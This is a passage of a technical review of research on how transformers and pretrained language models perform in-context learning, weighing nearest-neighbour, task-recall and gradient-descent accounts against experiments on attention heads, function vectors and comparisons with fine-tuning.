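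In the nearest-neighbour task, the first 20 inputs in each prompt have random binary labels, and each later input has the same label as the most similar earlier input. The transformer learned this perfectly, in line with proofs by Li and colleagues and by Wu and Cao that gradient descent can train a single attention layer to do 1-NN. The four other architectures that Bhattamishra and colleagues tested scored between 79% and 91%, although they came close to the transformer on most other tasks. The architecture therefore matters too, at least when the task requires looking up earlier examples.

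### Why the transformer failed at parity

On Parity-(10,2), the transformer matched neither baseline because it had barely learned to use the demonstrations. Its accuracy was 53.7%, slightly below the 55.5% one can get by ignoring the demonstrations and guessing the label from the number of ones in the query. If the query contains a single 1, for example, the correct label is 0 for 36 of the 45 possible pairs of relevant bits.

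1-NN does well on this task because the most similar demonstration usually differs from the query in at most one bit. A one-bit difference changes the label only if it falls on one of the two relevant bits, which has a 20% chance of happening. Averaging fails because no single bit is correlated with the label.

*Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) showed that transformers can learn two-bit parity if they are also trained on other types of function. A model trained only on parity made no progress in a million steps. With one other type of function in the mix, it started to improve after 26,500 steps on average. With five others, it started to improve after 2,300, although only a sixth of the prompts involved two-bit parity. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reproduced the speed-up on regression tasks.

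Before the improvement, the model's parity accuracy was about 55%, and its outputs closely matched the best possible prediction without the demonstrations. Changing the architecture can also help. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) reports that sparse parity can be learned by Mamba, which compresses the context into a small running state, and by a hybrid of Mamba and attention. The transformer's score in the table thus reflects a failure of training, so it isn't evidence for or against either account of what happens when training succeeds.

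### Two algorithms for one kind of function

The choice of training prompts can change the algorithm even when the functions stay the same. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained some transformers on conjunctions, using prompts that began with a teaching sequence, which is the shortest list of examples that rules out every function but one. The teaching sequence for a conjunction with $m$ conditions has $m+2$ examples.

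These transformers answered perfectly as soon as the teaching sequence ended, but did poorly on prompts with random demonstrations. Transformers trained on random demonstrations could still learn from a prompt that began with a teaching sequence, but they didn't exploit the sequence and so needed more examples. A third model, trained on an even mixture of the two, performed near-optimally on both kinds of prompt. A single transformer can apparently learn two procedures for the same problem and switch between them depending on the demonstrations.

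### GPT-2 with frozen weights, and direct tests of language models

To connect these results with language models, Bhattamishra and colleagues froze the 1.5 billion weights of GPT-2 XL, which had been trained on text, and trained only two small networks around it. One turned each bit string into an input vector, and the other predicted the label from GPT-2 XL's output.

The frozen model did somewhat better than nearest neighbours on conjunctions, but much worse than a fully trained transformer. It was almost perfect on the nearest-neighbour task. A frozen model of the same size with random weights did little better than chance, so the ability must have come largely from training on text.

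They then looked for attention heads that did the matching, counting a head if, on average, more than half of its attention went to the label of the most similar earlier input. In repeated runs, they found 8 to 10 such heads. GPT-2 evidently has heads that can find similar items and read their labels. But the new input network had trained on this task and could have learned to produce vectors that suit those heads, so we can't infer from this result how GPT-2 handles ordinary prompts.

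In the direct tests, language models received the bit strings as plain text, with an instruction to predict the last label and no extra training. LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did at least as well as nearest neighbours on conjunctions and majority functions of up to seven bits. With 15 bits, GPT-4 still did slightly better than nearest neighbours. Unlike the transformers trained from scratch, the language models did better than chance on parity and about as well as nearest neighbours.

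Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that the models must have learned from the demonstrations, since there are $2^{128}$ ways to label all seven-bit strings. I don't find this fully conclusive, because there are only 2,187 conjunctions and 128 majority functions of seven bits, and a language model has prior knowledge of ideas like "all of these" and "most of these". Also, with 45 uniformly random demonstrations, about 76% of five-bit queries and 30% of seven-bit queries have an exact copy in the prompt, so a model could answer many of them by looking up the same string. Bhattamishra and colleagues say they have no evidence that language models use nearest neighbours, gradient descent or any other specific algorithm.

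### Recalling a training task or fitting a new one

Most of these experiments drew a fresh function for every prompt. When the training functions come from a fixed set, a model can also do well by working out which of them produced the demonstrations. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this possibility for linear functions with noisy labels. If the training set contains $T$ weight vectors $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_T$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the lowest training error comes from

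$$\hat y=\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\,(\beta_t\cdot x_q),\qquad p_t\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i(y_i-\beta_t\cdot x_i)^2\Big).$$

This is a softmax-weighted vote over remembered tasks instead of demonstrations. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, for instance, if two tasks have total squared errors of 1 and 2 on the demonstrations, the better one gets 88% of the weight. Such a predictor does badly on a function unlike any in the training set. According to *The Illusion of Replacement*, Raventós and colleagues found that transformers behave this way when the number of training tasks is small. Above a critical number, they approach ridge regression, which also works for new functions.

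Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found the same pattern in a model with no attention layers. Their kernel regression treats the entire prompt as one long vector and compares it with whole training prompts, whereas the kernel votes in earlier sections compare the query with individual demonstrations. The kernel is fixed in advance, so training can't create new features or anything like an attention head.

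With few training prompts, their model predicts with the average of the training tasks. With more, it learns a term proportional to $\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$. If the training tasks average to zero and each feature has variance 1, the prediction at this stage is approximately

$$\hat y\approx\frac{1}{N+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

This is one-step GD with step size $N/(N+d+1)$, which Ahn and colleagues proved to be the best for a linear-attention layer. But the kernel model has no layer that could carry out a GD step. It produces this formula because the formula is the simplest useful polynomial in the entries of the prompt. Outputs that match one-step GD are therefore weak evidence about a model's internal computation, even when the step size also matches.

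Still more training prompts add higher-order terms, which pull the prediction towards the nearest training task and increase the error on new ones. Turnbull and Simon trace these terms to how the set of training tasks departs from a Gaussian distribution. They tested this on 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 tasks, by adjusting the tasks' kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With typical kurtosis, the transformer first generalised and later memorised. Reducing the excess kurtosis delayed memorisation, and removing it prevented memorisation throughout training. The number of tasks was the same each time, so it can't alone determine whether a transformer memorises. The theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, but *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence for a simplified model of text. When the documents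 cover enough topics, a general solution appears first and later gives way to a specialised one.

### Matching and recall inside one network

Two studies of small transformers identify the mechanisms behind this shift. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) gave each item in a fixed set a random label. Every prompt contained 100 labelled items and a query that copied one of them. A one-layer transformer stored the labels in its weights when the set had far fewer than 10,000 items, but learned to use attention to find the matching item in the prompt and read its label when the set had far more. Nguyen and Reddy explain the threshold as a race between these two ways of learning, in which memorising takes longer when there are more items. The task can't distinguish 1-NN from a search for an identical item, and because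 the labels are random, there is no rule for gradient descent to fit.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. There are no labelled demonstrations here, but the network still has to infer a rule from its context. It did so in two main ways:

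- **Matching.** The second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that came next. This amounts to a vote among exact matches.
- **Recall.** The second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages information about neighbouring pairs into one vector, which identifies the chain. A feed-forward network then retrieves that chain's probabilities from its weights.

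With fewer than about 94 chains in the training set, the networks learned recall without learning matching. With between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, they learned matching first and drifted towards recall with further training, so the mechanism found can depend on when in training a network is examined. With more chains than that, matching should persist indefinitely.

Gibson and colleagues also tested the recall mechanism by intervention. They took the averaged vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the chain the vector came from, as expected if later layers use the vector to determine which chain to recall.

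Such a vector can also support generalisation. Gibson and colleagues made matching impossible by forcing the second layer to attend equally to every position. Networks trained on enough chains could still predict sequences from new chains if their vectors were large enough to hold the necessary statistics.

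## Label retrieval and task summaries inside pretrained language models

Language models trained on ordinary text contain attention heads that retrieve labels from demonstrations resembling the query. They also contain heads that carry a compact summary of the task, which works for any query. The label retrieval favours the nearest-neighbour account, while the task summaries are harder to fit to either account.

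### Kernel regression in GPT-J

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) began *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* with a theorem about an ideal Bayesian predictor, which infers the probability of each task from the demonstrations and uses those probabilities to predict the next label. They assumed that the training text comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. They also assumed that each task has its own starting state, that a delimiter such as a line break signals a new example, and that different tasks produce clearly distinguishable text.

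Under these assumptions, the ideal prediction approaches the Nadaraya-Watson formula as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. The kernel is

$$K(x,x')=t(x)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}t(x'),$$

where $t(x)$ describes how the text $x$ changes the probabilities of the hidden states, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $t(x)$ over the training text. One part of the remaining gap shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. Another part does not shrink, and is larger when the task's text differs more from the training text as a whole.

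The theorem is no more evidence for a vote than for gradient descent. Its proof divides the sum of weighted labels by $n$ instead of by the total kernel weight, and the result is exactly one preconditioned gradient-descent step from zero on the features $t(x)$. The theorem also does not show that a trained transformer computes a vote or a gradient-descent step.

Han and colleagues tested a real model, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentiment. For each of the model's 448 attention heads, they used the largest attention weight anywhere in a demonstration as that demonstration's vote for its label. If the four reviews in the first section had weights of 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.08, "negative" would win with 0.13 of the total 0.16. The best head matched GPT-J's own prediction in 89.2% of cases and the true label in 86.4%. The heads that did well were in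 layers 16 to 21. Across six tasks, the head with the best average matched between 62% and 82% of GPT-J's predictions.

The accuracy of kernel regression depended heavily on the features used to measure similarity. On SST-2, it was 78.9% accurate with features from the best attention head, but only 50.3% and 52.3% accurate with features from two general-purpose sentence encoders, which is no better than guessing.

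These results show that a vote could produce many of GPT-J's answers, but they don't show that GPT-J uses one. With two labels, even unrelated predictions would agree about half the time, and 89.2% is the best of 448 results. Han and colleagues also observed the attention weights without altering them, so they can't rule out that the decision was made elsewhere and the head then attended to the labels that matched it. Such a head would reproduce the predictions just as well.

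Han and colleagues noted two exceptions to their account. Language models are sensitive to the order of the demonstrations, and they often tolerate random labels, which should make a vote over those labels unreliable. The researchers suggested that the models also rely on reasoning and linguistic cues outside the kernel.

### From induction heads to label tokens

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and "Harry" later appears again, the head predicts "Potter". It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the token after it. The representation of "Potter" then includes information about "Harry", which the induction head can search for. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such heads are the main mechanism of ICL.

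An induction head resembles 1-NN restricted to exact matches. New reviews rarely repeat old ones word for word, so classifying them requires the looser kind of matching, which heads in the frozen GPT-2 performed on bit strings.

Label tokens are a convenient place to store information about the examples. In the film-review prompt, the first "positive" follows "Superb acting and a moving story", so its token can gather information about that review. At the last position, the model then only has to compare the query with the label tokens.

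*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested both steps in GPT2-XL and GPT-J on sentiment, question type, news topic and emotion, with one demonstration per class. Stopping the label tokens from attending to earlier text in the first five layers changed the predictions sharply. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to randomly chosen other tokens, had little effect. In later layers, the last position's attention to the label tokens predicted the model's answer with an AUC of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance.

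They also removed the demonstrations and kept only the stored activations of the label tokens and of formatting words such as "Review:". GPT-J still gave the same label in 89% of cases, and its accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. With random tokens in place of the label tokens, agreement was 49%. The best of 20 random selections reached 71%, so other tokens also hold some of the information. The model evidently condenses each demonstration before processing the query, but it still keeps the demonstrations separate, as a nearest-neighbour method requires.

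Wang and colleagues drew a parallel with logistic regression. Suppose a head attends to one positive and one negative label token, with key vectors $k_+$ and $k_-$. The ratio of its two attention weights satisfies

$$\log\frac{a_+}{a_-}=\frac{q\cdot(k_+-k_-)}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

The right side is linear in the query vector $q$, like the weighted sum in logistic regression. But the classifier's weights are the difference between two key vectors and have not been adjusted to reduce the error on the demonstrations. A linear boundary in a model's activations is therefore not evidence of gradient descent.

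### Removing heads and connections

In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) used the labels "foo" and "bar", whose meanings give no clue to the answer. In both GPT-J and Llama-7B, they found six heads that favoured "foo" and six that favoured "bar". Disabling such heads cut average accuracy over five datasets from 87.6% to 24.4%.

Guessing would give 50%, so lost information alone cannot explain the drop. The 24.4% is an average over the cases in which they disabled the six heads favouring the correct label. Disabling Llama's "foo" heads lowered accuracy from 86.0% to almost zero when "foo" was correct, but raised it from 89.0% to 99.2% when "bar" was correct, because the model now answered "bar" to almost every query. The heads clearly help produce a label, but this result explains little about how they select it.

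Yu and Ananiadou proposed that the query and key matrices act as a learned measure of similarity. When they swapped the labels so that "bar" became correct, the "bar" heads' attention to "bar" tokens rose by 91% in Llama and 86% in GPT-J. However, the two demonstrations of the query's class always came last in the prompt, so heads that simply favoured recent labels would have responded the same way.

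Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, added a step before the label tokens. They found that the token just before a label, such as the colon in "Sentiment:", holds the best summary of the input. The label token receives this summary, and the colon after the query then retrieves label tokens with similar summaries. To test these steps, they cut the corresponding attention connections in every layer of Llama 3 8B. Its accuracy with four demonstrations was 68.6%.

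| Connections cut | Change in accuracy, points | Change when cutting as many random connections |
|---|---|---|
| Each demonstration's text to its colon | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Query's text to its colon | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Each demonstration's colon to its label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Labels to the query's colon | −10.2 | −0.1 |
| None, but all demonstrations removed | −17.9 | |

The demonstrations add 17.9 points, and cutting the query off from their labels removes 10.2 of those points. Label retrieval therefore matters, but some of the benefit must reach the query by other routes. For example, the query's colon may attend to earlier colons, where the model has already predicted a label for each demonstration. Cho and colleagues call their circuit dominant, but that seems too strong, because cutting its middle step removes only 3.4 points. The first row is also hard to interpret, because damaging the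 demonstrations did more harm than removing them.

Cho and colleagues' measurements help explain one of the exceptions that Han and colleagues report. The model represents texts at nearby positions more similarly, so the query attends more to recent demonstrations. Cho and colleagues treat this positional bias as evidence against kernel regression, but it rules out only kernels that depend on the texts alone. A kernel computed on the model's activations would have the same bias.

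### Matching by class

Gao and Gao (2026) give the most detailed account of label retrieval in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on two-class tasks, mostly with invented labels and up to twelve demonstrations. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 2, the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

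One experiment on Qwen3-4B used pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and copied activations from one run into the other. The value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect of swapping the two labels throughout the prompt. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87, and copying only the label tokens' key vectors in those layers lowered it by 2.35. So at each label token, the value vector holds the label and the key vector holds the class of the preceding sentence, as a similarity-weighted vote requires.

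Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 on average, so Gao and Gao concluded that the particular sentence doesn't matter. This evidence is weaker than it appears because some replacements would be closer to the query and others farther away, so the average could be near zero even if the heads compared individual sentences.

Their other evidence for matching by class is stronger. A single direction in the activations encodes the class at both labels' tokens. The model could not use classes that it didn't already represent linearly, such as those based on a word's third letter, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. On one such task, writing the missing class into the activations by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%.

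This similarity is much coarser than a distance between texts, because all demonstrations of the query's class count as roughly equally similar. It also depends on prior knowledge, because the model must already be able to recognise the class to which the demonstrations attach a new label.

Gao and Gao found no step resembling a gradient update, but the nearest-neighbour and gradient-descent accounts are hard to tell apart with such a simple key. If the key is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the demonstrations are balanced and correctly labelled, one step of gradient descent on these keys gives the same answer as a vote that favours matching keys.

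About ninety heads in Qwen3-4B take part in the retrieval. Removing twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74, about the whole margin on such prompts, while removing twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. Removing any one of these heads alone lowered the margin by at most 0.09, so testing heads one at a time would have missed most of the effect.

The circuit also works poorly until a label in the prompt repeats, which neither account predicts. The model retrieved the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six, whereas 1-NN needs only one example of each class. Gao and Gao traced the difference to a signal that registers whether any label has occurred twice. Without it, the retrieving heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy no particular label. Adding the signal artificially made correct answers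 more likely even without repeated labels.

Small transformers trained from scratch developed this signal only when repetition was useful. In one training set, the correct label could be predicted only if some label had occurred twice, and all four models that learned the task developed the signal. In two other training sets, retrieval always worked, and no model developed the signal.

The study also helps explain both of Han and colleagues' exceptions. The retrieving heads favour later demonstrations, and about two dozen other heads counteract this by suppressing the most recent label. The two effects do not cancel exactly. Reordering the demonstrations left the average margin unchanged but changed the margin by more than 1 on half of the prompts.

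Random labels harm performance less when the label words have meanings. Gao and Gao tested labels such as "animal" and "food", both normally and swapped. Depending on the model, 2.7 to 2.9 of the margin followed the demonstrations and 2.2 to 2.7 followed the words' meanings. The meaning-based part did not pass through the retrieval circuit. A model can therefore answer correctly from prior knowledge even when the demonstrations' labels are wrong.

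### Task vectors and function vectors

A function vector is a summary of a task that one can extract from a few attention heads and insert into another prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, credit the discovery to two groups working at the same time in 2023, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues, whose name for it was "task vector". To find the heads involved, Yin and Steinhardt used Todd and colleagues' method:

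1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as finding antonyms, and average each head's output.
2. Take other prompts for the task and shuffle their labels, so that the demonstrations no longer show what to do.
3. Replace one head's output with its average and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

The average comes from prompts with different queries and demonstrations, so it can't contain much that is specific to any one prompt. In most of the models, adding the combined averages of the best heads to a shuffled prompt still restored most of the normal accuracy.

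Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, taking the top 2% of heads on each measure. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Still, function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, so removing many heads of one kind also removes some of the other.

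They therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. Over 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each, removing function-vector heads substantially reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The gap between the effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads widened with model size, and in the smallest model the two effects were about equal.

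The conflict with earlier work comes partly from researchers measuring different things. According to Yin and Steinhardt, Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads lowered this score more than removing function-vector heads did. Olsson and colleagues noticed that removing most other kinds of head seemed to improve the score. They suggested that a model worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from its context.

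The result rules out literal copying as the main cause of few-shot accuracy, but not retrieval by class. Yin and Steinhardt measure induction scores on exact repeats of random tokens, so a head that matches sentences by sentiment could score poorly. Consistent with this reading, Gao and Gao found that removing the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3.2-3B raised the margin by about 1.

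The tasks also differ, because many of Yin and Steinhardt's have correct answers that do not appear in the prompt. If the demonstrations are "hot → cold" and "up → down" and the query is "big", voting among the labels cannot produce "small". A model needs something other than label retrieval to solve such tasks, so the importance of function-vector heads in them does not show how a model chooses between the labels "foo" and "bar".

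Both studies found that literal copying develops first. In Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Gao and Gao found that OLMo-2 7B could copy repeated labels at the earliest checkpoint they tested, after 42 billion tokens. The ability to retrieve labels by class appeared later, by 630 billion tokens, and never appeared in the 1-billion-parameter version.

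### What a summary without the query implies

Different queries have different neighbours, so a task summary formed without the query could support kNN only if it preserved all the demonstrations. A function vector averaged over many prompts doesn't preserve them, so a model that relies only on that vector can't be performing kNN.

Gradient descent, however, normally produces such a summary, the fitted weight vector. Averaging doesn't rule out gradient descent either, since the average of many weight vectors fitted to the same task would usually still perform that task.

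But the vector may only identify a task the model already knows, rather than encode a rule fitted to the examples in the prompt. Ten antonym pairs do not contain the antonym of an eleventh word, so the model must get that word from its weights. Gibson and colleagues found a recall mechanism of this kind in small transformers. They note that identifying a known process takes fewer observations than estimating a new one, which would make recall especially useful in short prompts.

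The summary would count as evidence for GD only if it changed with the individual demonstrations as GD predicts. Under one-step GD, for example, reversing one label should reverse that demonstration's contribution to the weights and leave the others unchanged. The task would also have to be new to the model, so that recalling a known task could not explain the result.

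## Tests of gradient descent in pretrained language models

Dai and colleagues tested the gradient-descent account on pretrained language models by comparing a model given demonstrations in its prompt with a copy fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. They concluded that the two behave alike. Two later papers dispute this conclusion, but a test borrowed from psychology gives it some indirect support.

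### Attention rewritten as fine-tuning

The argument starts from the match, described in an earlier section, between gradient descent on a linear layer and linear attention. The training inputs $x_i$ act as the keys, and the error signals $e_i$ act as the values. Each error signal is the gradient at the layer's output multiplied by minus the learning rate.

Dai and colleagues applied the same algebra in reverse. They dropped the softmax and split the prompt into demonstration tokens $x'_i$ and the query's own tokens, the columns of $X$. For a query vector $q$, attention then gives

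$$\big(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}\big)\,q,\qquad W_{\text{ZSL}}=W_VX(W_KX)^{\top},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{ICL}}=\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^{\top}.$$

The layer would apply only the first matrix if there were no demonstrations ("zero-shot learning"), and the second matrix is the change that the demonstrations cause. Dai and colleagues call the value vectors $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients" because they correspond to the error signals.

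But the derivation doesn't require value vectors to be errors. In gradient descent, $e_i$ depends on how wrong the current prediction is, while $W_Vx'_i$ is a fixed linear function of one token's vector. That vector could contain an error that earlier layers computed, but the algebra holds either way, even for random weights. With softmax attention, the demonstrations also take attention away from the query's own tokens, so the output is a weighted average of the demonstrations' part and the query's part, not a simple sum. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may be more complex than their version.

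### The comparison with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six datasets, using up to 32 demonstrations. The datasets were SST-2, SST-5 and MR (sentiment), Subj (subjective or objective sentences), AGNews (news topics) and CB (whether one text implies another). To keep fine-tuning as close to ICL as they could, they updated only the key and value matrices and went through the demonstrations once, in the order of the prompt.

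ICL was more accurate. In the smaller model, accuracy averaged about 55% without demonstrations, 64% after fine-tuning and 75.5% with ICL. Part of the gap may come from the choice of demonstrations, since Dai and colleagues selected the set that gave the best validation results. They then measured similarity in four ways:

| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the errors corrected by fine-tuning that ICL also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
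| Cosine between the two changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention weights on the query's own tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to demonstration tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

The first measure needs to be compared with ICL's overall accuracy. On SST-2, the smaller model with ICL corrected 91.8% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected, but it also answered 92.7% of all queries correctly, so it would have scored about as well on a random selection of queries. On SST-5 and CB, the measure was well above ICL's overall accuracy, though CB has only 56 validation examples. The measure also leaves out the many errors that only ICL corrected.

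The second measure is the cosine similarity between the changes that ICL and fine-tuning make to the attention output. A cosine of 0.2, or an angle of about 78 degrees, is clearly above chance in a space with so many dimensions, but most of each change is orthogonal to the other.

Dai and colleagues also offered a practical argument. Optimisers often use momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward, so they added a running average of earlier value vectors to attention. In a model with 350 million weights, this raised average few-shot accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. The improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence about how ordinary attention works. The change also favours recent tokens, and Dai and colleagues note that this is known to help language models.

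### Similarity scores in untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-weight model and found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length one before computing the changes, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Suppose the output without demonstrations is a vector $z$ of length 1. ICL adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds another, $r'$, both of length $\sqrt3$. In a high-dimensional space, all three are almost perpendicular, so the two new outputs have length 2. After scaling, the changes are

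$$\frac{z+r}{2}-z=\frac{r-z}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{z+r'}{2}-z=\frac{r'-z}{2}.$$

Both now contain $-z/2$, and their cosine is $1/4$, which is higher than either score in the table. Real changes may be smaller than in this example, but removing the scaling did lower the average score from 0.187 to 0.102.

The third measure compares the attention weights themselves, so a fine-tuned model can score well by barely changing. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the weights instead and got an average of 0.267.

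They then ran both corrected measures on models that can't do ICL because they have had no training. One had random weights throughout. The other kept the trained model's token embeddings and normalisation layers but had random weights elsewhere. These are the averages over five datasets:

| Similarity between ICL and fine-tuning | Trained model | Trained embeddings only | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
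| Changes in attention output | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Changes in attention weights | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The result in the first row leaves the attention-output measure with little value as evidence. If a random network scores as high as a trained one, the similarity must come from something they share, such as the architecture or the text of the demonstrations. A score that training doesn't raise fails to support the claim that ICL mimics fine-tuning, but it doesn't refute the claim either, so Deutch and colleagues go a little too far when they call this strong evidence against it.

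The second row is less damaging because the trained model scored higher on average. The comparison also leaves out AGNews, where the trained model scored highest on both measures (0.18 and 0.50).

### Information from later layers

Deutch and colleagues also raised an objection that doesn't depend on any metric. During ICL, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, a restriction they call layer causality. In fine-tuning, the model first makes a prediction, and the error then travels backwards from the last layer to the first. The update to layer 5 therefore depends on layers 6 and above, whose results don't yet exist when layer 5 processes a prompt.

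To test whether the influence of later layers on each layer's update matters, they designed a form of gradient descent that removes it. Each layer's output skips the later layers and goes directly to the model's final prediction stage, and the error of that prediction updates only that layer. This raised the similarity to in-context learning from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention-weight changes, although both scores fell on AGNews.

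Deutch and colleagues are cautious about these gains. The new method produces much larger gradients, which alone could affect the scores, and they didn't tune its learning rate. Still, the method gives defenders of the account a version of gradient descent that a forward pass could plausibly carry out. A 2024 workshop paper, *In-Context Learning behaves as a greedy layer-wise gradient descent algorithm*, takes a similar position for networks with several layers.

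Defenders of the gradient-descent account can also turn to a different version of it. In Dai and colleagues' version, gradient descent changes all the layers of the language model, whereas in the constructions of von Oswald and colleagues it changes only a small regression model inside the network. Deutch and colleagues stress that these are different hypotheses under one name, and their measures test only Dai and colleagues' version.

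### Hand-built weights and real ones

Against the second hypothesis, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi argue that networks trained only on regression prompts show what a transformer can learn, not what it learns from ordinary text. They also compared von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built matrices with the weights of LLaMa-7B. At that model's vector size of 4,096, the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, and the value matrix about 75%. Far fewer of LLaMa's weights are close to zero.

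This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. If we rotate every token vector and adjust the matrices to match, the layer computes the same thing, but its matrices have hardly any zeros. There is no reason for a language model to store inputs and labels in separate coordinates, so we wouldn't expect to find the construction in its sparse form. Singular values would make a better test, because a rotation leaves them unchanged.

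Their objection about the step size is harder to dismiss. The hand-built projection matrix contains $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, so the weights are correct for only one value of $N$, while a language model accepts any number of demonstrations. The objection applies to linear attention in particular, because softmax attention divides by a sum that changes with the prompt.

Shen and colleagues also examined versions of GPT-J saved between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. The weights kept changing, but few-shot performance hardly did. They conclude that proving in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for one setting of the weights isn't enough. This is a fair criticism of the proofs, but the finding isn't evidence against gradient descent, because many different weights can implement the same algorithm.

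### LLaMa on natural tasks

In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B one, two, four or eight demonstrations from AGNews, SST-2, CB or RTE, which, like CB, tests whether one text implies another. They also fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations for 200 passes at four learning rates. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods shared, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were.

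ICL and fine-tuning differed on all three measures. Two ICL runs with the demonstrations in different orders shared more of their top tokens than ICL did with any fine-tuned model. The gap was about as large in three smaller models, down to GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion parameters. With a single demonstration, some version of fine-tuning came close to ICL's accuracy on each dataset, but which version did so varied by dataset.

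Fine-tuning a large model for 200 passes on eight examples is likely to overfit, as Shen and colleagues point out, and the results were poor:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

Scores on two-label tasks can fall below 50% because the correct label had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. The experiment shows that ICL isn't equivalent to this kind of fine-tuning, but Dai and colleagues had proposed a different kind, with a single pass over the demonstrations and updates to only the key and value matrices.

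The overlap measure can also be low when gradient descent is certainly present. Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, and most pairs shared few of their top tokens. Low overlap with ICL is therefore not enough to show that ICL is something other than gradient descent.

To test for a small internal model, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, and found similar gaps. The value matrix is a reasonable place to look because it holds the internal model's starting weights in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. But those weights fill only one block of the matrix, and Shen and colleagues fine-tuned all of it, in randomly chosen layers. They also say they couldn't search all the possible subsets of weights.

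Shen and colleagues' argument from the order of the demonstrations, described in an earlier section, counts equally against plain kNN. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on order if it processes the examples one at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' version. Shen and colleagues tested two such methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Across ten orders of eight AGNews demonstrations, LLaMa's output probabilities varied much more with ICL than with either method. But they first measured the fine-tuned models after 20 passes, and found that sensitivity to order declined with further training, so a single pass, where order should matter most, remains untested.

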